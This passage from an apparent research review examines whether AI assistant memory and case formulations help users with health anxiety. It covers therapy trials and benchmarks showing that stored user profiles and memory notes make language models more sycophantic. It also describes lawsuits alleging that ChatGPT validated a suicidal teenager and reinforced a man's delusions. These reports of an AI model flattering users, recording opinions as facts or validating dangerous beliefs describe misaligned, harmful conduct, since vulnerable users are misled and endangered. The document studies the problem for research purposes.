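The result for adolescents supports the adult finding but is not independent of it. Li, Gleeson and colleagues (2024), in *The efficacy of personalized psychological interventions in adolescents*, pooled seven studies and estimated an effect of 0.21. They used a Bayesian analysis, which combines new data with a starting assumption, in this case the adult figure of 0.22. With more neutral assumptions, the estimate hardly changed, but its interval included zero. Li and colleagues also describe an experiment in which twelve research teams received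 the same client's daily records and recommended targets for treatment. The teams varied a great deal in how they analyzed the records and why they chose their targets, so using recorded data does not remove the disagreement among clinicians about causes.

Studies without a comparison group report much larger figures. *Personalizing cognitive processing therapy with a case formulation approach* reports an open trial in which 23 patients received a standard treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder with a formulation added. They improved by between 1.10 and 1.92 standard deviations from before treatment to after it. These figures include the effect of the standard treatment itself and any recovery that would have happened anyway, so they cannot be compared with the 0.22.

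*Randomized evidence on AI-enabled personalized treatment planning for adults* (Yildiz and Yildiz, 2026) is a meta-analysis of software that covers adaptive chatbots, decision support for clinicians and statistical rules for choosing treatments. Across seven trials with 757 participants, symptoms of depression fell by 0.35 more than in the control groups. For anxiety, which is Ruth's problem, the difference was 0.08 and could easily have been zero. The benefit tended to be larger where the control group received no active treatment, and those comparisons test the whole program rather than personalization alone. Most of the trials date from before 2024 and did not use large language models. No one has yet tested the question directly by giving one assistant a formulation in its prompt for half of its users and not for the rest.

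### Measuring symptoms and warning the therapist

In measurement-based care, patients regularly fill in a short questionnaire, often before every session, and the therapist sees the scores. This requires no theory of the patient. The most studied system uses the Outcome Questionnaire (OQ-45), which has 45 items and takes about five minutes. Software compares each score with the patient's expected course of recovery and alerts the therapist when the patient falls well behind, which researchers call being "not on track".

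Scores fluctuate from week to week, so the system needs a rule for what counts as real change. The usual rule counts a change as real if it exceeds 1.96 times the standard error of a difference between two scores, SD × √(2(1 − r)), where r is the questionnaire's reliability. On the OQ-45, a rise of 14 points or more counts as deterioration. Lower reliability raises the threshold, which makes unreliable judgments poor for tracking patients. With a reliability of .9, a change has to reach 0.9 standard deviations. With .33, the lowest figure for a single clinician in Mumma and Smith's study, it would have to reach 2.3 standard deviations if a different clinician made the second rating.

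Therapists need the alerts because they seldom notice by themselves when clients get worse. Hannan and colleagues (2005), in *A lab test and algorithms for identifying clients at risk for treatment failure*, compared therapists' predictions of which of their clients would do badly with predictions from rules based on questionnaire scores. According to later accounts of the study, the therapists expected three of about 550 clients to end up worse, and forty did. The rules flagged every client who deteriorated, 85 percent of them by the third session. Hatfield and colleagues (2009), in *Do we know when our clients get worse?*, also concluded that clinicians may have difficulty seeing deterioration. The therapists they surveyed most often said they detect it through worsening symptoms, which therapists tend to miss.

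The value of catching every case depends on the number of false alarms, since a rule that flagged everybody would catch every case too. Suppose a rule caught all forty patients who got worse and also flagged a fifth of the 510 who did not. It would produce 142 alerts, and 102 of them would be false. This is tolerable in a clinic, because a false alarm takes the therapist a few minutes of questions.

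Researchers have studied whether the alerts help patients far more thoroughly than they have studied formulation. de Jong, Conijn and colleagues (2021), in *Using progress feedback to improve outcomes and reduce drop-out, treatment duration*, combined 58 studies with 21,699 patients and found that feedback improved symptoms, with an effect size of 0.15. Fewer patients dropped out, with an odds ratio of 1.19, which would cut a dropout rate of 25 percent to about 22 percent. Treatment was no shorter, and too few studies had followed patients afterwards to show whether the gains last.

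The reviews disagree most about patients who are doing badly, the ones feedback should help most. Earlier meta-analyses by Kendrick and colleagues, Lambert and colleagues, and Østergård and colleagues each covered a different selection of studies. Østergård's team looked only at PCOMS, a system of very short scales that clients fill in at each session. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Measurement Feedback Systems in Treatment*, by Rognstad, Wentzel-Larsen and colleagues, again found a larger effect for patients not on track.

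| Meta-analysis | Feedback systems | All patients (effect size) | Patients not on track (effect size) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kendrick and colleagues, 2016 | OQ-45 and PCOMS | No overall effect | 0.22 |
| Lambert and colleagues, 2018 | OQ-45 | 0.14 | 0.33, or 0.49 with support tools |
| Østergård and colleagues, 2018 | PCOMS | 0.22 | No effect |
| de Jong and colleagues | Any | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Rognstad and colleagues | Various | 0.14 | 0.29 |

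Therapists use the support tools in the table after an alert. The tools assess how the therapy itself is going, which helps the therapist look for the reason for the alert. The result for these tools is the most interesting in the literature for anyone designing an assistant, because it suggests that measurement helps patients more when it prompts someone to investigate. But the figure of 0.49 is based partly on two studies that shared one archival control group, and according to de Jong and colleagues, Lambert and colleagues did not correct for this overlap.

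The evidence conflicts on whether feedback prevents deterioration. Shimokawa, Lambert and Smart (2010) reported in *Enhancing treatment outcome of patients at risk of treatment failure* that two of three forms of feedback prevented treatment failure, but they drew only on their own group's studies. De Jong and colleagues found no effect on the share of patients who got worse. They also found that, among patients not on track, effects were smaller in studies that did not involve a developer of the feedback system.

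The measured benefit also depends on the questionnaire. In studies of PCOMS, the benefit was 0.35 on the system's own scale and 0.15 on other questionnaires given to the same patients. PCOMS's scale may be more sensitive, but clients who know their therapist will see the score every week may also learn to rate generously. An assistant that asked people every night how they felt would face the same problem.

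Feedback also doesn't help if nobody acts on it. In a Dutch trial that de Jong and colleagues cite, only half the therapists actively used the reports, and only their patients benefited.

### Clinical and statistical prediction

The therapists who missed so many deteriorating clients were not unusually poor judges. Psychologists have compared experts' predictions with simple formulas since at least 1954, when Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. Meehl called a prediction clinical if a person made it by weighing the information in their head, and statistical if it came from a fixed rule derived from past cases. He found about twenty studies comparing the two, and in nearly all of them the formulas did as well as the experts or better.

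Later reviews found the same pattern, with a modest gap. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove et al., 2000) combined 136 studies of predictions in psychology and medicine. Formulas were about 10 percent more accurate than clinicians on average. Formulas were clearly better in 33 to 47 percent of the studies, depending on the analysis, and clinicians were clearly better in 6 to 16 percent. Experience did not close the gap, and clinicians did worse relative to formulas when they had interview material. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (Ægisdóttir et al., 2006) covered only mental health practitioners and found a 13 percent advantage for formulas in its most rigorous set of comparisons.

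Formulas predict better than clinicians largely because they are consistent. They weight each piece of information by how well it predicted outcomes in past cases, and they give identical patients identical predictions. A clinician may give more weight to whatever was vivid that day, and rarely learns how the predictions turned out. Meehl also described when a clinician should overrule a formula. A formula may correctly predict that a man goes to the cinema every week, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should expect him to miss it. Ruth's atrial fibrillation in November is a similar exception. But experts who are allowed to overrule a formula tend to find such exceptions too often.

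A language model that reads forty conversations and concludes that Ruth is getting worse is making what Meehl called a clinical prediction, not a statistical one, even though it runs on a computer. Nobody has fitted its weighting of the evidence to the recorded outcomes of similar people, and a change of wording may change its answer. An assistant would have the advantage of a formula only if it used one, for example by passing questionnaire scores to a tested rule.

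### Measurement and explanation

A weekly score on a health anxiety questionnaire would show whether Ruth's fear is growing, while a formulation would be a hypothesis about what sustains it, such as reassurance. Dozens of controlled studies have found a small, fairly consistent benefit from repeated measurement. Formulation has been tested in only a handful of small trials, with mixed results, and clinicians often disagree about the causes they infer.

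Writers on AI memory sometimes use evidence for progress tracking to support formulation, which has weaker evidence. Jewell and colleagues cite measurement-based care to show the value of following a user over time. Their design also includes "pattern memory", which would record recurring thoughts, avoidance and maintaining factors, much as a formulation does. They call this layer inferential and ask for validation and clinical oversight. But the studies of feedback used scores from standard questionnaires, so they support tracking symptoms but did not test pattern memory.

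The same limit applies to software that estimates mood from how someone writes. de Jong and colleagues counted only feedback from standardized measures, given at three or more points in treatment. A model's estimate that Ruth sounded worse this week is another inference, even if the system stores it as a number. Counting the nights she asks about the flutter is closer to measurement, though the count might fall because she has started asking a different app.

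However, clinicians can test a formulation against measurements, as Mumma and Mooney did with daily ratings. Without scores, they can keep using a formulation for months merely because it sounds right.

### Formulation as shared understanding

Many therapists would say that these trials miss how a formulation helps. In their view, working it out together with a therapist helps the patient feel understood and begin to make sense of frightening experiences. A better working relationship, which therapists call the alliance, might be worth having even if symptom scores are no better. In *Evaluating the Role of Formulation in Counselling Psychology*, Challoner and Papayianni (2018) ask whether formulations should be judged by their usefulness rather than their accuracy.

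There is some evidence that formulation helps, but most of it comes from professionals rather than patients. Challoner and Papayianni describe a 2009 pilot study by Berry and colleagues, in which a clinical psychologist helped 30 psychiatric staff develop formulations of their patients. Afterwards the staff felt they understood the patients better, blamed them less and were more optimistic about treatment. This is valuable on a ward, where blame affects how staff treat people, but the ratings came from the staff. In a small 2003 study of therapy for psychosis, Chadwick and colleagues asked both therapists and patients. Therapists felt that sharing the formulation had improved the therapeutic alliance, but the patients' ratings did not change. Some patients found the formulation reassuring, and some found it upsetting to see their difficulties set out.

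For an assistant, the argument supports a formulation that the user has seen and helped to write. If Ruth and the assistant agree that asking brings an hour's relief and then more worry, she might recognize what is happening the next time she reaches for her phone. A note she never reads cannot give her that understanding. It could help her only by improving the assistant's replies, and the trials give little reason to expect that.

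### What the trials took for granted

The patients in all these studies were in treatment. They had come for help with a psychological problem and had consented to a trial. Ruth has done neither; she asked whether her heart is all right, and she believes her heart is the problem. A therapist would take time to get her agreement to test another explanation before acting on it, but an assistant working from a stored formulation could easily skip that step.

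The therapists also had training and, in many settings, a supervisor who might notice that a formulation no longer fitted. Feedback depends on a person who can respond to an alert by changing the treatment, calling the patient or asking a colleague. An assistant that detects deterioration has fewer options and nobody to sort true alarms from false ones. Even clinics lose much of the benefit in ordinary use. *Using progress feedback to enhance treatment outcomes*, a narrative review, notes that outcomes in routine care are about half the size of those in controlled trials.

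In treatment, patient and therapist also agree on what should change, so they can tell whether the formulation is helping and have a reason to stop once they have achieved that change. Conversations with a general assistant have no agreed endpoint, and the assistant uses the same memory when Ruth is worried about her heart as when she wants help with recipes or emails. None of the trials measured what happens when an assistant brings a formulation into tasks like these.

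The trials may understate how much a formulation would help an assistant's user, because patients without an individual formulation still received a good standard treatment, such as exposure for phobias. An assistant without a formulation currently gives Ruth the same reassurance every night, so a formulation might improve on that by more than 0.2. A standard rule might do so too. Therapists who treat health anxiety routinely help patients cut down on reassurance, whatever their history. An assistant could offer the same help to anyone who keeps returning to a question that a doctor has already answered, while still checking for new symptoms. It would need a record of how often Ruth has asked, but not a theory about her father.

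## Experiments on whether memory makes assistants more agreeable

Researchers can test fairly easily how stored information about a user affects a language model's answers, which treatment trials cannot show. They ask a model the same question with and without that information, and count how often the answer wrongly sides with the user. Several groups published such experiments in 2026, and in most of them memory made most of the models more agreeable.

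### Advice for 38 students

Most of these experiments use invented users. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), Jain, Park and colleagues recruited 38 real users, all students at American colleges. For two weeks, the students asked their ordinary questions to a chatbot that ran on GPT 4.1 Mini and kept everything in one continuous conversation. They sent about 90 queries each, on subjects from coursework to food to stress.

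The researchers then took ten posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. In all ten, the forum's users had decided that the writer was in the wrong. The researchers reworded the posts so that any student might have sent them, and five models replied. GPT-4o counted a reply as sycophantic only if it contained no hint that the user had done something wrong. Its verdicts matched the majority of three human annotators 81.5 percent of the time.

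Each model replied under three conditions: with no context, with the student's own conversations in the prompt, and with a memory profile (a description of the student that a model had written from those conversations).

| Model | Sycophantic replies with no context | Change with the student's conversations | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
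| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

The changes are in percentage points, so Gemini 2.5 Pro sided with the user in about 30 percent of cases without a profile and about 75 percent with one. Llama 4 Scout's figures are less reliable than the rest because it produced gibberish with 38 percent of the students' conversations, which the researchers had to exclude.

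In three of the models, a short profile increased sycophancy much more than the full conversations it came from. But the profile came with an instruction to personalize the reply, which Jain and colleagues suspect mattered more than the information. Some of the effect had nothing to do with the user. When the researchers filled the prompt with unrelated conversations generated by ChatGPT, sycophancy still rose by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout and 9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro.

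The study also tested whether models slant explanations toward a user's politics, a subtler kind of sycophancy than open agreement. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini explained policies on topics such as taxes and abortion, with and without a student's conversations in the prompt. The students rated how close each explanation came to their own views on a four-point scale. On average, including the conversations made no significant difference. But the models had also guessed each student's politics, and when the student rated the guess very accurate, the explanation was rated a quarter to half a point closer to the student's views than when the model had declined to guess. An accurate user model can therefore increase sycophancy. In the advice test, by contrast, how well these two models had understood a student's personality made no significant difference.

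The sample was small, with 38 students over two weeks. Companies do not let outsiders test their memory features directly, so the researchers had to build the profiles with a simple method from earlier research. The actual memory features in ChatGPT or Gemini might do better or worse.

### Separating the person from the prompt

A larger experiment by researchers at Meta helps show whether the profile's content matters. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 3,298 messages, each written for one of 953 synthetic personas to draw agreement from the model. They counted agreement as a failure only when the user's claim called for correction or qualification, which matters because an assistant should agree with people who are right.

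Placing a one-paragraph profile of the right persona directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points on average. A profile of a different persona made little difference, and a long conversation about math and science slightly reduced agreement. So for these models, the increase depended on the profile's content and not just on the prompt's length.

Sycophancy rose in all 14 models, but by very different amounts, such as 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini and 0.3 for Claude 4.6 Opus. The profile had less effect when about 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of conversation separated it from the message. The same note may therefore cause more sycophancy when a system retrieves it and inserts it beside the question than when it sits at the top of a long chat.

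Two other results are relevant to people like Ruth, the invented user with health anxiety. The profile's effect was the same for high-stakes claims as for medium-stakes ones, so the models were no more careful when more depended on the answer. Even with no profile, the models agreed inappropriately with 34 percent of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14 percent from users who seemed open to it.

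### What memory extraction leaves out

Both of those experiments gave the model a ready-made profile or a complete conversation. *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) tested commercial memory systems that extract their own notes. Its benchmark, MIST, starts from 598 multiple-choice questions with known answers. Of these, 398 concern science and medicine, and 200 are moral dilemmas on which crowd workers largely agreed.

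For each question, a language model invented a misconception that would lead someone to a particular wrong answer. Two models then acted out a conversation of up to four turns each, in which the "user" kept insisting on the misconception and the "assistant" politely corrected it. Finally the model under test answered the original question. It had either no context, the full conversation, or the notes that Mem0, MemOS or Zep had extracted from the conversation. The researchers define sycophancy as

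P(y = b | z = c),

where c is the correct answer, b is the wrong answer suggested by the misconception, z is the model's answer with no context, and y is its answer with the conversation or notes. The condition z = c leaves out questions that the model would have gotten wrong anyway.

Without context, GPT-5.2 answered about 190 of the 200 moral questions correctly. It switched to the user's side on 5.7 percent of those questions (about 11) when given the full conversation and on 41.2 percent (about 78) when given Mem0's notes. The other models showed the same pattern.

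| Model | Full conversation | Mem0 | MemOS | Zep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 6.1% | 41.0% | 34.6% | 17.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.6% | 40.2% | 22.3% | 15.9% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 6.4% | 55.3% | 47.9% | 21.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 16.2% | 69.8% | 61.1% | 31.8% |
| MiniMax 2.5 | 9.1% | 46.7% | 30.6% | 17.3% |

These figures are for moral questions and are averages of three runs, so GPT-5.2's differ slightly from the five-run figures above. The paper's "25x" figure comes from Claude Sonnet 4.6's rise from 1.6 to 40.2 percent. It applies only to that model and is high in large part because the model's starting rate was very low.

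The effect was far smaller on science and medicine. GPT-5.2's rate rose from 1.1 percent with the full conversation to between 2.6 and 3.7 percent with the memory systems. This is probably because a model can check a scientific claim against its training knowledge, while a stored moral view looks more like a preference to respect. Many questions people ask about their own lives, such as whether they were right to stop speaking to a friend, are closer to the moral questions.

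Bensal and colleagues blame the extraction of notes from conversations, because the notes mostly record what the user said and drop the assistant's corrections. To check this, they varied the stored text and the prompt around it separately. With a minimal prompt, the moral sycophancy rate was 27.7 percent for extracted notes and 12.6 percent for the full conversation. With the prompt that normally introduces memories, the rates were 31.2 and 21.4 percent. Extraction therefore explains much of the problem, but not all of it, because presenting the full conversation as "memories" also raised the rate by almost nine points.

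When the researchers replaced the notes with ordinary summaries, sycophancy was lower at every length they tried, so shortening the conversation was not the cause. A summary can record that the user believes one thing and the assistant explained another, but a list of facts about the user has no obvious place for the assistant's explanation. In Ruth's case, such a list could include her belief that the flutter means heart disease and omit what the assistant told her about it.

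With Mem0, the assistant's earlier response had almost no effect on sycophancy. The moral sycophancy rate with GPT-5.2 was 43.7 percent when the assistant had agreed with the misconception and 42.1 percent when it had firmly objected. If the user then admitted the mistake, the rate fell to 6.9 percent. User-centered notes record a change of mind only if the user states it.

Accurate memories had a similarly strong effect in the other direction. When the user had held the correct view, the memory systems moved GPT-5.2 from a wrong answer to the right one on 38 to 43 percent of science questions and up to 87 percent of moral ones. The moral figure covers only about ten questions per run, because GPT-5.2 seldom got one wrong, but it is consistent with the model generally following its memories whether or not they are true.

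The researchers tried three fixes on Mem0, again with GPT-5.2, and checked whether each one made the system worse at recalling facts from long conversations.

| Version of Mem0 | Moral sycophancy | Science sycophancy | Factual recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 41.0% | 4.3% | 73.6% |
| Warning that memories may be mistaken | 26.5% | 2.4% | 72.6% |
| Extraction from both sides of the conversation | 20.3% | 2.2% | 75.2% |
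| Summaries in place of notes | 12.8% | 1.3% | 75.7% |

None of these fixes is ready for a product. To make Mem0 process the assistant's replies, the researchers labeled them as the user's, so the notes often attributed the assistant's correction to the user. The summaries could not revise old information and would probably accumulate contradictions. Even the best version left moral sycophancy at about twice the 6.1 percent that GPT-5.2 showed with the full conversation. Still, the fixes show that much of the increase came from how Mem0 wrote its notes, which developers can change.

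### When a model should use what it remembers

An assistant that ignored its memory would avoid memory-induced sycophancy, but the memory would then be useless. Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore measured both harm and usefulness in *PersistBench*. They gave 18 models short lists of remembered facts about a user, followed by a question. In 200 cases, the list contained a belief or trait that should not have affected the answer. In another 200, it contained facts from an unrelated part of the user's life. In another 100, the model needed the remembered facts to answer well.

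The median failure rate was about 97 percent for sycophancy and 53 percent for leakage from unrelated parts of life. GPT-5.2 had the lowest sycophancy rate, at 59 percent. The researchers asked each question three times and counted a failure if any answer was sycophantic. A model that fails 97 percent of cases by that rule could be failing on as few as 69 percent of individual answers, since 1 − (1 − 0.69)³ is 0.97. They also used a search procedure to find the combinations of memories and questions most likely to cause failures. The benchmark is therefore good for comparing models and defenses, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary users get sycophantic answers.

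The leakage results are especially relevant to psychological notes because an assistant uses the same memory for a person's worries and for everything else. Facts about someone's education and formative experiences leaked into answers about health in 61 percent of the relevant cases. A note about Ruth's father's heart attack might influence a reply about her running shoes.

Filters that reduced sycophancy by screening memories before they reached the model also lost some of the memories' benefit. When Pulipaka and colleagues kept only memories whose wording closely matched the question, sycophancy failures fell from 88 to 14 percent, but failures to use a helpful memory rose from 20 to 97 percent. Having another model choose the memories preserved most of their usefulness but left sycophancy almost unchanged. *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs* (2026) reports a better compromise, a selective filter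 that reduced sycophancy on factual questions in every model tested and lowered accuracy much less than removing all memories did.

Relevance is a poor guide to which memories are safe. *Memadapter* (2026) used only test cases in which the stored memory was both accurate and highly relevant to the task. Adding the memory still cut accuracy from 96.0 to 77.3 percent, and every answer that changed from right to wrong shifted toward the memory. A memory that Ruth likes reassurance would be of this kind, since it is true and relevant to her question.

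Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested seven memory systems on five kinds of task in *MemSyco-Bench* to see where errors occur. Models had to keep a user's beliefs out of factual answers, use a preference only where it applied, follow evidence that contradicted a memory, use the latest version of a changed preference, and personalize a reply when appropriate. For three of the systems, running on the small model Qwen3-8B, about 61 percent of errors occurred when the system had retrieved the relevant memory but the model misused it.

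Their results complicate the case against extraction, because the full conversation made the model about as sycophantic as extracted memories did. On factual questions, the newer model DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave sycophantic answers 18.7 percent of the time with no memory, 32.5 percent with Mem0 and 32.7 percent with the full conversation. MIST's conversations contained an explicit correction that extraction could drop, while in these the user's belief came up in passing. Keeping the full conversation probably helps only if someone in it disagreed with the user.

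Of the tasks in these benchmarks, the one with changed preferences comes closest to revising a formulation. One system, A-Mem, retrieved both the old and the new preference in nearly 99 percent of cases, but Qwen3-8B then answered correctly only 24 percent of the time. Keeping every version of a hypothesis would not be enough if the model cannot identify the current one.

A general instruction to use memory only when appropriate made DeepSeek-V4-Flash better at following evidence over memory in some setups, but it made personalized replies worse by 13 to 21 points. Asking the model "Are you sure?" tended to reduce accuracy, so prompting a model to rethink its answer is not enough to make it reconsider the memory.

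### Agents that write their own notes

An assistant that decides what to save can agree with a user's claim in one chat and then assume it is true in later ones. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, using 16 models and two programs for running personal agents, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw. In each of 1,600 tasks, a simulated user made a dubious claim during a five-turn chat. The researchers then deleted the conversation but kept any notes the agent had saved, and asked three neutral questions in a new chat.

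In one task the user insists that throwing things away is never right and calls the alternative "Sentimental Archiving". The agent saves this as a preference. Later the user asks for a decluttering guide for a client, without mentioning the method, and the agent tells the client to catalog every item.

Agents relied on the claim in 68.1 percent of follow-up chats when they had saved it and in 35.6 percent when they had not. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect of saving the claim, because an agent that readily accepts a claim is more likely both to save it and to repeat it. But the difference was still 28 percentage points among runs of the same task.

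In 38.8 percent of runs, the agent saved the claim with more authority than the user had given it, for example by recording an opinion as a fact about the user's background. In 25 percent, the note left out where the claim came from. An agent could distort a remark about the user's psychology in the same way, saving "she wondered whether she worries too much" as "she has an anxious personality".

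The most recent models did much better overall. With Hermes-Agent, the rate at which later answers relied on the claim fell from 70.8 percent for GPT-5.5 to 15.2 percent for GPT-6-Sol, the newest OpenAI model in any of these experiments. This improvement is consistent with the small or absent effects for GPT 5.1 and Claude 4.6 Opus in the other studies. But among the latest models from four families, the rate was still much higher with a saved claim (40.8 percent) than without one (16.8 percent). The gap suggests that developers are reducing sycophancy in conversation faster than they are reducing the influence of stored notes. Most of the other models in these experiments are older, so their absolute rates probably overstate the problem in current products.

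Mao and colleagues also tried to reverse the effect in one model, MiniMax-M3. When the user took the claim back in conversation, reliance on it in follow-up questions on the same subject fell only from 36.3 to 33.6 percent with Hermes-Agent. Asking the agent to correct or delete the note lowered it to 30.3 percent, and telling the agent to treat every note as unverified lowered it to 27.8 percent. In MIST, a retraction had nearly eliminated the effect, probably because users changed their minds before the system wrote its notes, whereas these users did so afterwards. Someone who corrects an assistant's impression of them may therefore need to change the stored note as well.

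A strong instruction against saving such claims worked about as well as editing them later. It cut the share of runs with a saved claim from 22.8 to 14.2 percent and reliance on the claim from 35.3 to 29.3 percent. If a saved note raises reliance by about 32 points, saving 8.6 fewer notes per hundred runs would explain only about three points of that six-point drop. The instruction probably also made the agent more skeptical of the claim and led it to word the remaining notes more cautiously.

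### The missing experiment

In all of these tests, the assistant's memory holds beliefs, preferences or general profiles. The results show that ordinary personalization often makes models more agreeable, but none of the stored notes gives the model a reason to disagree. A case formulation might give it one, because it can record that the answer a person wants keeps their problem going. OpenAI reports that its temporary notes about signs of danger improve crisis detection, but those notes do not record why somebody keeps asking the same question.

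*MindTailor* (Han, Cho and Bak, 2026) is the closest published work. It describes a system that reads the earlier Reddit posts of someone seeking support, writes a case formulation that includes the patterns keeping their problems going, drafts a reply from it and revises the draft several times. Psychology graduates and 50 people who had written posts seeking support on Reddit preferred its replies to those of other systems. They rated qualities such as empathy, helpfulness and personalization, but nobody measured whether the replies expressed disagreement when they should have.

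Some evidence suggests that scoring replies for warmth can itself cause sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values as likely to reward agreement, including supportiveness and empathy, and trained a small model using grading instructions for each. For every value, training the model to show the value led to more frequent inappropriate agreement than training it to suppress the value, by 3 points on average.

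No one appears to have published a direct test of how a formulation affects an assistant's disagreement with the user. Such a test would give one model the same message from the same user and change only the stored text.

| Stored text | Example for Ruth | What the comparison would test |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | How the model behaves without memory |
| Preference | Likes quick reassurance about her heart | Whether ordinary personalization increases agreement |
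| Factual log | Has asked about this flutter on 40 evenings; a doctor examined it in spring | Whether the facts are enough by themselves |
| Log with a general rule | The same log, plus advice not to keep repeating a doctor's verdict | Whether advice that fits anyone works as well as a theory of Ruth |
| Log with a formulation | The same log, plus the hypothesis that reassurance maintains her fear | Whether the hypothesis adds anything |
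| Log with someone else's formulation | The same log, plus a hypothesis about a man who avoids parties | Whether any clinical-sounding text makes the model firmer |

The last comparison is modeled on Schulte's phobia trial, in which some patients received a treatment plan designed for someone else. The notes should be about equally long and appear in the same place in the prompt. Researchers should also run every version with and without an instruction to personalize, since Jain and colleagues could not separate the effect of that instruction from that of the profile.

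The messages need to include cases where agreement is right and cases where the formulation is dangerous. If every correct reply withheld reassurance, a model that always withheld it would get a perfect score. Some of Ruth's messages should therefore mention a new symptom, such as fainting, and others should describe a decision that deserves support. Some of the formulations should be wrong or out of date.

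Clinicians who do not know which note the model received would then score the replies. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) describes a suitable standard from the treatment of delusions: acknowledge the person's distress without endorsing the false belief. The clinicians would separately count replies that gave in when the model should have resisted, and replies that resisted or overlooked a warning sign when it should have helped. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference δ between two error rates that average p, researchers need about 16p(1 − p)/δ² messages for each version. Detecting a fall in inappropriate agreement from 30 to 20 percent would require about 300 messages for each version. Detecting a rise in missed warnings from 1 to 3 percent, which could matter more, would require nearly 800.

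Simulated users would make this practical. *DMT-CBT* (2026) uses simulated therapy clients who reveal their core beliefs and coping strategies only indirectly. Because researchers specify these in advance, they would know which formulation was correct. A simulation could also test revision over several conversations, as *Alliance Rupture and Repair in Simulating Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Dialogues* (2026) does within one session. Its system updates the formulation after a strained exchange and uses the new version for every later turn. In one example, the client feels pushed for details, so the counselor stops pressing for exact thoughts but keeps the planned technique. An experiment would have to check that the system can keep changing its approach in this way without abandoning its plan, because a system that revises its formulation whenever the user is displeased could gradually become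 sycophantic again.

However, a simulated client cannot show whether the formulation helps. If the researchers write into the prompt that reassurance maintains the client's fear, the client will probably get better when the assistant stops reassuring, even if real people would not. Testing whether the formulation helps requires a randomized trial of people with health anxiety who have seen a doctor and agreed to take part. Over several months, the researchers would mainly measure participants' scores on a standard anxiety questionnaire and how often they sought reassurance anywhere, including from friends and other apps. They would also need to record every delay in getting medical care, since a participant who stops asking about a flutter may have recovered or may have learned to ignore a symptom.

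## Crisis cases and tests of short-term safety notes

The evidence on memory in a crisis comes from deaths reported in court cases or the press and from tests with simulated users, because no ethics board would let researchers make an assistant forget that a randomly chosen group of users had said they wanted to die.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024. He died by suicide on April 11, 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. In their *First Amended Complaint*, they allege that he came to confide in ChatGPT about anxiety, loneliness and eventually suicide, and that it validated what he said and kept him talking.

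Adam's parents blame persistent memory, among other features. OpenAI had switched it on by default, and Adam left it on. His parents allege that ChatGPT stored his values, beliefs, tastes and influences, built a "comprehensive psychiatric profile" and used it to keep him engaged. According to the complaint, memory also held his age and that he had called ChatGPT his "primary lifeline". OpenAI added dreaming only in the month he died, so for nearly all of this period memory was the early list of saved notes. Such a list can hold many personal facts, but whether Adam's amounted to a psychiatric profile is in dispute.

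His parents also make almost the opposite allegation in the complaint, that OpenAI programmed ChatGPT to ignore accumulated evidence and assume innocent intent in each new exchange. OpenAI's moderation software, which is separate from memory, had flagged 377 messages in his chats for self-harm, rising from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April.

Both allegations could be true, because stored details can shape an assistant's tone without affecting its safety decisions. But they call for different remedies. If ChatGPT used a profile to hold Adam's attention, it should have stored less about his personality. If it failed to act on months of warnings, it should have been required to keep a record of danger and use it in safety decisions.

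OpenAI answered in November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company called the death a tragedy, denied that ChatGPT had caused it, and said ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. OpenAI also said he had told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts that began years before he used it. MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) adds that, according to the company, he had told ChatGPT that he repeatedly reached out to people he trusted. According to PC Gamer, OpenAI accused the family of quoting his chats selectively and gave the court the full transcripts under seal. The family's lawyer called the response "disturbing".

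The two sides thus agree that Adam told ChatGPT a great deal about his risk, but disagree about what it did with the information. The figure of 100 referrals is hard to interpret without the transcripts, because it doesn't show how often ChatGPT dropped the subject afterwards or whether one day's referral affected the next day's replies.

The case is still pending. At the end of January 2026, a San Francisco judge grouped it with 12 others, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). By December the group had grown to 33, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A central question is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would shield the company from the stricter standards of product liability law. The families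 argue that OpenAI chose emotional intimacy over safety and that such choices are product defects. Eight state attorneys general filed their own suits against OpenAI in October, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026).

### Two other cases

The *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) concerns a man who, during a manic episode, spent weeks sharing his delusions with GPT-4o in ChatGPT. Lines told it that he was Jesus Christ, said he wanted to "come home" to God, and begged for help. He then attempted suicide and survived. The complaint alleges that OpenAI's systems stored everything he wrote and built a psychiatric profile that GPT-4o used to calibrate itself.

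If that is accurate, memory may have made the delusion more convincing. A man who says on Monday that God has chosen him, and finds on Tuesday that the assistant treats this as fact in a new chat, could easily mistake the repetition for confirmation. A psychiatrist would also have written down the belief, but as a symptom. Mao and colleagues' agents sometimes saved a user's opinion as a fact, so an assistant could record a delusion the same way, but nobody has established that this happened to Lines.

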